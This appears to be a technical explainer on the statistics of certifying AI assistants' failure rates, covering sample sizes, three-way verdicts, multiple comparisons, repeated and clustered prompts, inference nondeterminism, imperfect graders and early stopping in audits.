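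Here too, the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes 683 queries per group, and distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 14,750. Comparisons between low failure rates need especially large samples. To tell an assistant that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 1.2%, the auditor needs about 42,700 queries for each.

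Finding no significant difference between groups doesn't show that they are equal. If an audit sent 3,840 queries in each of two languages and found an 11% failure rate in both, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 1.4 percentage points either side of zero. A provider that wants to claim equal treatment should state the largest difference it considers acceptable, and the auditor should check that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

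### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The crudest verdict compares the observed failure rate with the pass mark. An assistant that fails on 1.2% of prompts would have an observed rate below 1% in about 30% of audits with 300 queries. The auditor should compare the limits of an interval with the mark instead, which allows for three verdicts:

- Pass, if the upper limit on the failure rate is below the pass mark.
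- Fail, if the lower limit is above the pass mark.
- Inconclusive, if the pass mark lies between the two limits.

Each limit can be a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit. The auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% between them, because any given assistant is on one side of the mark and only one of the two verdicts can be wrong. (Someone who reads the two limits together as an interval should call it a 90% interval.)

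With 628 queries and a 1% pass mark, the assistant passes with at most 2 failures and fails with 12 or more. Anything from 3 to 11 is inconclusive.

| True failure rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.03% | 40% | 60% |
| 3% | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

The inconclusive range can't be much narrower with 628 queries, even though it looks very wide. For example, seven failures give an observed rate of 1.1%, which could easily come from an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.8% or 1.5%.

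An inconclusive result withholds the certificate, so it protects the customer as well as a fail under a two-way rule would. If the assistant is good, it still counts as a false fail. But it lets the auditor publicly distinguish an assistant shown to break the requirement from one whose results are unclear. Under a two-way rule, an assistant with 3 failures and one with 30 have both "failed the audit", although the auditor has shown a breach only for the second. That matters if the provider's reputation or a contract depends on the result.

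A provider that gets an inconclusive result is likely to ask for another audit. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each audit, so it is more likely than not to pass at least one of 14 separate audits. The certificate should therefore list every earlier audit of the same version.

### A count threshold in practice

Many audits reach a verdict by counting suspicious results and comparing the count with a threshold. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold to detect providers that secretly make a model's answers longer. Customers usually pay for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a provider that pads its answers earns more from the same question.

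The auditor sends each of 20 questions in two separate requests, once as it is and once asking for step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 queries. An honest service should give a much longer answer to the second version, while a service that already pads its answers has little room to lengthen them. A question scores 2 if the answer doesn't get longer, 1 if it gets longer by at most 60%, and 0 otherwise. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and raises the alarm if the total is at least 3, so two questions can be enough if one scores 2 and the other 1.

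Chen and colleagues measured the error rates on four open-weight models, with five methods of padding and 20,000 simulated audits for each setting. Without a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), an honest service set off the alarm 0.02% of the time on average. With the harmless system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the average was 1.83%, and one model, Qwen3-32B, reached 7.30%. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on an ordinary setting that the auditor can't see. The two rival methods they tested were much more sensitive to this setting. The false-alarm rate of one, which compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from about 5% to 37% under the same prompt.

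The headline detection figure of 85.1% is an average of the alarm rate over every possible share of padded requests, from none to all, so it isn't the chance of catching any particular cheat. The alarm requires evidence from at least two questions. If a provider pads only 10% of requests, fewer than two of the 20 original questions will be padded in about 39% of audits. With 50 questions, that happens only about 3% of the time, which helps to explain why the average detection figure rose to 94.4%.

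The false-alarm rate also rose, to 0.35%, because the threshold stayed at 3 while the number of questions grew. A simpler rule shows how fast this rate can grow. Suppose an auditor raises the alarm at three suspicious answers, and an honest service gives a suspicious answer 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 7.5% with 20 questions and 46% with 50. If only 1% of honest answers look suspicious, the rates are 0.1% and 1.4%. A count threshold is meaningful only for the sample size and background rate its designer assumed.

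Chen and colleagues then audited 15 commercial services and flagged seven. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest score that triggers a flag, and one of the unflagged services scored 2. They flagged four of the five services offering GPT-5.4 mini, while all four offering GPT-4o mini scored 0. Dishonest providers might prefer the newer model, but perhaps an honest GPT-5.4 mini adds less text when asked for its reasoning. The researchers had set the 60% limit using open-weight models and did not adjust it for the services. They don't accuse any provider, because nobody outside the companies knows how the services were configured. Under a three-way rule, most of the seven results would probably be inconclusive until someone has measured how each model behaves when served honestly.

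### Several claims at once

Suppose the rule covers 20 categories of prohibited answer, such as fraud and weapons, and the customer wants the assistant to fail on fewer than 1% of the prompts in each. Certifying an overall failure rate below 1% doesn't establish this. If each category makes up a twentieth of the prompts, the assistant could fail on nearly 20% of the weapons prompts and none of the others, and its overall failure rate would still be below 1%.

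One approach is to issue 20 separate certificates. If the auditor tests each category with 299 queries, each certificate has a 5% chance of being a false pass when its category is at the pass mark. An assistant at 1% in every category would then receive at least one false certificate 64% of the time. To keep the probability of any false certificate at 5%, the auditor can divide α by 20, which gives 0.25% per category. This is the Bonferroni correction. The zero-failure rule then requires

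ln(0.0025)/ln(0.99) = 596.1,

or 597 clean answers in each category and 11,940 altogether. Because α enters through its logarithm, covering 20 claims instead of one only doubles the number of queries per claim. Bonferroni's correction also holds when the categories are related, for instance because the same weakness causes failures in several of them.

The other approach is to issue a single certificate stating that the assistant meets the standard in all 20 categories, and only if it passes the test in every category. This needs no correction. If the assistant's failure rate is 1% or more in any category, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of receiving the certificate. So 299 clean answers per category are enough, or 5,980 altogether.

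The cost falls on good assistants. One that fails on only 0.1% of prompts in every category has to give 5,980 acceptable answers in a row, and the probability is

0.999⁵⁹⁸⁰ = 0.25%.

The auditor would refuse this assistant a certificate 399 times out of 400. As with a single claim, the auditor can fix this by sending more queries and allowing some failures. With 773 queries per category (15,460 in total) and up to three failures allowed in each, the risk of a false pass is still at most 5%, and this assistant would pass about 85% of the time.

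| Plan | Queries in total | What an assistant at 0.1% everywhere receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 certificates, 597 clean answers each | 11,940 | about 11 of the 20 certificates on average |
| One joint certificate, 299 clean answers per category | 5,980 | the certificate 0.25% of the time |
| One joint certificate, up to 3 failures in 773 per category | 15,460 | the certificate about 85% of the time |

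The choice between a joint certificate and separate ones depends on what the customer will do with the result. A customer who would deploy the assistant only if every category is safe needs the joint certificate. If the customer can switch off the categories that don't pass, separate certificates are more useful, but the auditor has to run the extra queries the correction requires because people will rely on each certificate individually.

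A third kind of claim concerns the best of several candidates. A provider might submit 20 versions of the assistant and ask the auditor to certify whichever does well. This claim does need a correction for the number of candidates, because each bad version could pass by luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* measures this risk using claims that at least one of many small circuits exceeds a pass mark. In the false claims, the best candidate was half a percentage point below the mark. Testing every candidate on the same 100 prompts and accepting the claim if any observed rate exceeded the mark endorsed these false claims 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. A valid certificate that allowed for the number of candidates made no such mistake in 3,600 audits.

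The same paper tests an "all of them" claim, that no pair of components in a network reaches 90% success. The networks had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs each, and the auditors ruled out every one with only about two queries per pair. Most pairs failed both times, which would happen at most 1% of the time if the true success rate were 90%. The assistant's audit can't be that quick, because a good assistant is only slightly more likely to give an acceptable answer than one at the 1% pass mark. Each acceptable answer adds very little evidence, so the auditor needs hundreds of them for every category.

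### What laws and guidance ask for

Official guidance on evaluating language models tends to describe what to consider when choosing a sample size and to leave the number to the evaluator. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and gives no minimum number of queries or confidence level. In August 2026 NIST opened another draft on testing, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that requirements and methods can vary significantly between applications, which is a reason to doubt that one number could suit them all.

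NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The auditor has to decide which of the two to certify before choosing n. The assistant's certificate concerns the larger population, since the customer wants to know about future prompts. All the sample sizes above assume this too, because they treat the prompts as random draws. If an auditor put every question in a fixed benchmark to a model that always gives the same answers, the result would have no sampling error, but it would certify only those questions.

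The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a power analysis, which relates n to the chance of detecting a real effect, and a number of test items and trials that balances statistical power against the budget. It describes whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice as an open question. The advice mainly covers what models are capable of, and excludes red teaming and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The assistant's audit is a propensity evaluation, so even this guidance doesn't directly cover it.

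NAAIMES also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, which for the assistant depends mainly on where the prompts come from. To turn these requirements into a sample size, an auditor also has to choose a pass mark, a tolerance and the error rates.

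New York City's requirement under Local Law 144 for "statistically significant" bias audits comes closer to a rule about sample size, but the amount of data needed to meet it grows as the disparity in the hiring tool's selection rates shrinks. If a tool selected 15% of one group of applicants and 10% of another, an auditor would need about 680 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If it selected 11% and 10%, the auditor would need nearly 15,000 in each.

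## Sampling noise: repeated answers, related prompts and imperfect graders

The sample sizes so far assume that each query gives independent evidence and that the grader marks every answer correctly. An auditor who sends each prompt ten times, or writes ten prompts from one template, gets less evidence than from the same number of unrelated prompts. Grading errors bias the measured failure rate, and sending more queries doesn't remove that bias.

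### Variation between prompts and between answers

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the assistant may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. The elicitation probability, θ, is the chance that a given prompt produces a prohibited answer when the auditor sends it once. The failure rate p is the average of θ over the prompt distribution.

Suppose two assistants, one brittle and one erratic, both have a failure rate of 1%. The brittle assistant always gives a prohibited answer to 1% of prompts and never to the others. The erratic assistant has a 1% chance of giving a prohibited answer each time it receives a prompt, whatever the prompt is. An auditor who sends 299 different prompts once each has a 5% chance of seeing no failures from either assistant. An auditor who picks one prompt at random and sends it 299 times still has a 5% chance of seeing no failures from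 the erratic assistant, but a 99% chance of seeing none from the brittle one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts that correspond to these assistants. Let B be the variance of θ from prompt to prompt, and let W be the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance between answers to the same prompt. For answers scored 0 or 1, B + W = p(1 − p). Averaging k answers to one prompt divides W by k but leaves B alone, since the prompt is still the same prompt. With K independent prompts and k answers to each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

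(B + W/k)/K.

The share of the variance that lies between prompts, ρ = B/(B + W), is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. It is 1 for the brittle assistant and 0 for the erratic one. Replacing B with ρp(1 − p) and W with (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) gives

p(1 − p)/(Kk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance with Kk independent queries. Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Dividing the number of queries by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent queries that would give the same precision. For 300 prompts with 10 answers each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 answers give the same precision as about 545 independent queries.

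| Answers to each of 300 prompts | Queries sent | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 545 | 400 | 316 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,071 | 500 | 326 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 | 545 | 330 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 2,752 | 594 | 333 |

However many times the auditor repeats the prompts, the effective sample size never exceeds K/ρ, which is 600 in the middle case.

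The value of ρ depends heavily on what the auditor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36.43% of the variance in originality and repeated runs of the same model for 10.56%. For the quantity of output, the shares were 4.22% and 33.70%. Differences between models accounted for most of the rest. If interactions are ignored, these shares imply that ρ for a single model is about 0.78 for originality and 0.11 for quantity. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts would then be worth about 380 independent queries for measuring originality and 1,500 for measuring quantity.

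An auditor can estimate ρ by sending some prompts twice. Suppose 1,000 prompts, sent twice each, produce 20 prohibited answers. If ten prompts fail both times, ρ is close to 1, and if 20 prompts fail once each, it is close to 0. With so few failures, the estimate is rough.

The auditor doesn't need to know ρ to issue a zero-failure certificate. A prompt gives k acceptable answers in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, which is at most 1 − θ. An assistant at the 1% pass mark therefore has at most a 0.99ᴷ chance of a clean record over K prompts, so 299 prompts are enough whether the auditor sends each one once or ten times. But the auditor can't use repeats to claim a lower limit on the failure rate. An auditor who treated 3,000 clean answers to 300 prompts as independent would calculate an upper limit of 0.1%, yet a brittle assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would produce such a record 22%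 of the time.

### When repeats are worth buying

For a fixed number of queries, the design effect is smallest at k = 1, so an auditor who can draw new prompts freely should send each one once.

Repeats make sense when new prompts are scarce or expensive, for instance because a specialist has to write each one. If a new prompt costs c times as much as an extra answer, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

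k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 and prompts that cost nine times as much as answers, the best plan takes three answers to each prompt.

Repeated answers also make sense when the claim concerns a fixed set of prompts, such as 300 questions listed in a contract. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, so B drops out and the variance is W/(Kk). For a claim about those 300 prompts, the 3,000 answers give an estimate as precise as 6,000 independent queries would, compared with 545 for a claim about future prompts. The figure exceeds 3,000 because covering every prompt equally removes the variation in which prompts are drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that people seldom want this narrower claim, and compares it to a driving-theory test whose questions are public.

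Repeats are more useful when the audit compares two versions of the assistant. A prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so if both answer the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference between their scores. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores halves the variance of the difference, so the audit needs half as many prompts. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The remaining variation is mostly between answers to the same prompt, which repeats reduce. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a model that solves about half of them. Two models tested separately have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing their answers problem by problem and averaging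 over repeats lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

Repeats sent close together may share conditions that the auditor can't see. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies one, the current date, which some providers insert into the hidden instructions before every prompt. With those providers, a hundred answers collected in one afternoon are all generated with the same date in the instructions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, warns that a model's drift over time looks like noise in data from a single occasion, and auditors have to test for it separately.

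### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Commercial APIs don't guarantee this. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), "results will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero.

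Rounding can make an API answer the same prompt differently, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. A computer that keeps a limited number of digits returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and common software changes the order of additions with the size of the batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

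Most of these differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the runs have chosen different words, each continues from its own text, so the rest of their answers can differ widely.

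Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens from each answer. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation, which may help explain why providers don't routinely work this way.

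Hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (the chips that run the models), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points with the common 16-bit format BF16, and zero with 32-bit numbers. AIME is a very short test, so a few changed answers have a large effect on the score. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

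Fixing the order of additions solves the problem only for one kind of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the software from Thinking Machines Lab still depends on the GPU architecture, and proposes a version that gives identical results across architectures. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe another source of variation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network, the parts that process a customer's token can depend on what else is in the batch. An auditor who compares an API with a reference model has to allow for these harmless differences.

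Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied token probabilities instead of finished texts. They ran four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips at batch sizes from 2 to 16 and found similar variation in every model. The variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for those with probabilities near 0 or 1. This suggests that numerical noise matters most on prompts where the assistant could plausibly either refuse or comply, and hardly at all where it is almost certain to refuse.

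Answers can differ in wording and still get the same grade. A grader checking Feynman's birthplace would have accepted all 1,000 answers, because Queens is part of New York City. For the audit, ρ depends on how often the grades differ, so 80 distinct texts that all get the same grade provide no more information than a single answer. But grades can vary too. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks in 2025, with settings meant to be deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run.

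Some reasoning models reject or ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API returns an error when a request sets the temperature for one of these models, while DeepSeek's documentation says that its reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. When DeepSeek's R1 was sent the same problem twice at temperature zero in the study, it gave the same final answer with two different derivations. An auditor who relies on temperature zero should first check that the setting has an effect.

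Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a bad idea unless customers use the assistant at that temperature. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 100% and every chance below it becomes 0%. This removes the variation between answers to the same question, but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that. The average score can also change. Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of giving a prohibited answer to one prompt in twenty and never gives one to the others, so its overall failure rate is 1%. At temperature zero it would probably refuse every time, and the auditor would certify behaviour that customers don't get.

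### Identical and stored answers

Some services store an answer and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so ten copies of a stored answer count as one observation. With ρ = 1, the design effect is 10, and sending 300 prompts ten times each gives only as much information as 300 queries. The same is true if the model generates a new answer each time but always produces the same text, because the auditor learns nothing from the repeats.

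If the assistant runs at an ordinary temperature but repeats a long answer word for word, the auditor should suspect that the API is returning a stored answer. The copies are then a single random draw, so they can't show how the assistant usually responds to that prompt, and a customer who asks after the stored answer expires may get a different one. Many providers save money by storing the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt, but this doesn't cause the same problem because the model still samples a new answer.

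### Related prompts and clustered error bars

An auditor who sends each prompt only once can still have too little evidence if many of the prompts are related. Suppose the auditor writes 300 requests for fraud instructions and has a language model reword each one in ten ways. The 3,000 prompts are all different, but the ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect applies as before, except that ρ is now the correlation between answers to versions of the same request.

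*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, separates three sources of variance: the difficulty of the item, the wording and the run. With K requests, w wordings of each and k answers to each wording, the variance of the average is

(item variance + wording variance/w + run variance/(wk))/K.

With ten queries per request, an auditor gets a smaller variance by sending ten wordings once each than by sending one wording ten times. Only adding more requests reduces the part of the variance that comes from differences between requests. The rewordings must also be ones that the stated distribution would produce.

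Miller's paper brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, into the evaluation of language models. The method needs no separate estimate of ρ. For each answer, the auditor takes the score minus the overall average, adds these differences up within each family, and squares the total for the family. The standard error is

√(sum of the squared family totals)/n,

where n is the number of answers. If the scores within a family are unrelated, the differences largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they move together, the family totals are large.

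Suppose 3,000 answers, ten from each of 300 families, include 30 failures, so the observed failure rate is 1%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. The clustered formula gives 0.17 points if the failures fall in 30 different families, but 0.57 points if they are all ten answers in each of three families. The larger figure is the same as the standard error from 300 independent queries.

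Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Roughly worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics questions in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
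| RACE-H (questions on shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information. For MGSM, where every family has ten members, the ratio implies that ρ is about 0.28. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this calculation, and its paper says all its methods are decades old.

Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, which needs many independent families. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested that approximation on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. When the questions came in families and the sample was small, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors were reliable. Only a Bayesian model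 that included the families produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as stated at every sample size.

Their simulations drew success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so most were far from the extremes. The standard error is harder to estimate when the failure rate is 1%. If the sample has no failures, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero. The clustered standard error is barely more trustworthy when all the failures come from two or three families.

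For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the normal approximation. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. Their criticism is fair if the interval only needs to be right 95% of the time on average, but the customer wants a firm limit on false passes. A one-sided Wilson limit would certify the assistant after 268 clean answers instead of 299, and an assistant at the pass mark would pass 6.8% of the time.

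The auditor can keep the exact guarantee with related prompts by counting families instead of answers. A family fails if any of its answers fails, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the number of failed families. The share of failed families can't be lower than the failure rate, so an upper limit on that share is also an upper limit on the failure rate. This method makes an erratic assistant look worse than it is. With ten answers per family and a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 1% of its families would fail.

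*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses a generalized linear mixed model to estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. The 2026 report applies this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy on the wider population of questions, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two tasks where the models averaged about 83%, they answered each question about a table of penguins more consistently than each logic question, but the penguin questions differed more from one another. An auditor would therefore gain less from repeating the penguin questions, even though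 the average scores are similar.

Such a model has plenty of data to fit when 22 systems each get many questions wrong, but almost none when a single assistant has three failures. Its estimate would then depend mainly on its assumptions, so counting families is a cruder but safer method for the 1% certificate.

### When the grader is wrong

More prompts, wordings and repeats reduce the random part of the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that collecting more data with the same scoring method does not change that method's effect. Grading more answers with an overly strict grader, for example, does not correct for its strictness.

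Let g be the probability that the grader flags an acceptable answer, and m the probability that it misses a prohibited one. The share of answers that the grader flags is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)g.

False flags matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and could be wrongly flagged. If an assistant has a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the grader catches every prohibited answer but also flags 1% of acceptable ones, about 1.1% of answers will be flagged. The chance of 299 answers without a flag is then 0.989²⁹⁹, or under 4%, compared with 74% for a perfect grader.

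Missed failures hurt the customer instead. If the grader never flags a good answer but misses 20% of prohibited ones, a flagged share of 1% means a true failure rate of 1%/0.8, or 1.25%. An auditor who certifies "below 1%" after 299 unflagged answers has therefore shown only that the true rate is below 1.25%. To certify 1%, the auditor has to show that the flagged share is below 0.8%, which takes 373 unflagged answers.

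When both error rates are known, solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − g)/(1 − g − m).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The corrected failure rate can be negative. For example, if the grader flags 0.8% of answers, g is 1% and m is 20%, the corrected rate is −0.25%. The auditor can report zero as the estimate, but still has to calculate an upper limit.

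In practice nobody knows g and m exactly. The auditor estimates them by having people label some answers and comparing the labels with the grader's marks. If people label N₀ acceptable answers and N₁ prohibited ones, separately from the n answers in the audit, the variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²g(1 − g)/N₀ + p²m(1 − m)/N₁]/(1 − g − m)².

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, the grader wrongly flags g = 1% of acceptable answers and misses m = 20% of prohibited ones, and the auditor sends 3,000 independent queries. If the auditor knew the grader's error rates, the standard error would be 0.27 percentage points. If the auditor has to estimate them from 500 acceptable answers and 100 prohibited ones, the standard error rises to 0.62 points, which is more than the failure rate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the uncertainty about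 g. Even with unlimited queries, the standard error would still be 0.56 points. People would have to label about 2,100 acceptable answers to make the uncertainty from g as small as the uncertainty from the 3,000 queries.

Having a person check every flagged answer takes much less work. In this example the grader flags about 1.4% of the 3,000 answers, so the person reads about 42. If the person judges them correctly, the false flags disappear and g is effectively zero.

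Checking flagged answers doesn't find the failures that the grader missed, so the auditor still needs an upper limit on m, the grader's miss rate. Suppose the grader missed 20 of 100 prohibited answers in the labelled set. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the auditor can allow 2.5% for error in the limit on m and 2.5% for the audit itself. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on m is then 29.2%. The auditor has to show that the grader flags and the person confirms fewer than 1% × (1 − 0.292), or 0.708%, of answers, which takes 520 queries without a confirmed failure.

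Finding the 100 prohibited answers may be the hardest part. If the assistant's failure rate is 0.5%, auditors would need about 20,000 queries to collect them. They may have to take examples from an older model or provoke them with jailbreaks, and those may be easier for the grader to recognise than the assistant's own failures. The estimate of m would then be too low. The labelled answers can also be related, and 100 answers from ten templates provide much less information about m than the binomial limit assumes.

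## Stopping an audit early without losing the guarantee

The plans so far fix the number of queries before the audit starts. Many auditors instead watch the observed failure rate as the answers come in and stop once the results meet a chosen convergence tolerance, such as a change of less than 0.1 percentage points over the last 100 queries or an interval narrower than one point. (Hartmann and colleagues' fairness audits also stop at an interval width.) Stopping this way can save many queries, but it doesn't give the certificate any stated confidence level.

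### When the estimate stops moving

A running average settles down even when it is wrong, because new answers move it less as the total grows. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, the observed rate typically moves by about 0.1 percentage points over the last 100 of 1,000 queries, but its standard error is still 0.3 points. An auditor who stops because the estimate has barely moved could easily be off by half a point.

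The problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose the auditor checks after 100 queries and again after 200, and has seen no failures. The estimated failure rate has not changed, so the auditor stops and certifies the assistant. But an assistant with a 1% failure rate gives 200 acceptable answers in a row 13% of the time, so the probability of a false pass is at least 13% instead of 5%.

Stopping when the interval reaches a target width tends to favour samples with too few failures. By the normal formula, an interval of ±0.5 percentage points takes about 1,520 queries if the observed failure rate is 1%, but only about 760 if it is 0.5%. An auditor whose sample has too few failures by chance therefore stops early, while one whose sample has too many keeps querying, and the later answers can correct the estimate.

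An auditor might also stop when more queries no longer seem worth the money. At a 1% failure rate, going from 1,000 queries to 1,100 narrows the interval only from ±0.62 percentage points to ±0.59. Stopping there may be sensible, but the auditor still couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 1.5%.

### Repeated looks and repeated audits

An auditor who accepts either no failures in 299 queries or one in 473 has a 7.6% chance of passing an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% pass mark. If the auditor also accepts two failures in 628, three in 773 and four in 913, the chance rises to about 12%, although each of the five rules is valid when used alone.

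Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value (the probability of results at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. This happens because the observed rate fluctuates around the true rate and will eventually differ from it by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

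Repeating the whole audit has a similar effect. An assistant exactly at the pass mark that has a 5% chance of passing each audit has a

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

chance of passing at least once in five tries. This is higher than the 12% from five looks at one growing sample, because fresh audits share no data. Retesting mainly helps systems near the pass mark. An assistant that fails on 2% of prompts has only a 0.24% chance of getting through 299 queries without a failure, and a 1.2% chance of doing so at least once in five audits.

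The customer can still allow a retest if the contract says so in advance. With two attempts, each can have a 2.5% chance of a false pass, so each requires 368 acceptable answers in a row instead of 299. An assistant with a 0.1% failure rate would then pass at least one of the two audits about 91% of the time. A single audit that allows one failure in 473 queries gives it about the same chance of passing.

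The same correction works for repeated looks. An auditor who plans five looks can test at the 1% level each time, so an assistant without failures would need 459 acceptable answers to pass. Dividing the 5% equally is stricter than necessary, because results that share most of their data tend to agree. In 1977 Stuart Pocock published a less strict correction that uses the same critical value at every look. For a two-sided 5% test with five looks, that value corresponds to a level of about 1.6% per look.

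*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's correction to the scores of 206 vision-language models on a leaderboard of 31 benchmarks. Stopping when the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Stopping when extra data added little precision saved 44%, and the intervals were only 0.132 points wider than with the full data.

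The 80% saving depends on the original size of the benchmarks. Estimating a simple failure rate to within ±2.5 points takes at most about 1,540 independent queries under the normal approximation, so an auditor who needed only that precision could have planned a smaller sample from the start. Checking results during the audit is more useful when the auditor doesn't know the variance in advance, or when the system is far from the pass mark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that comparing two similar models may still take almost the whole benchmark.

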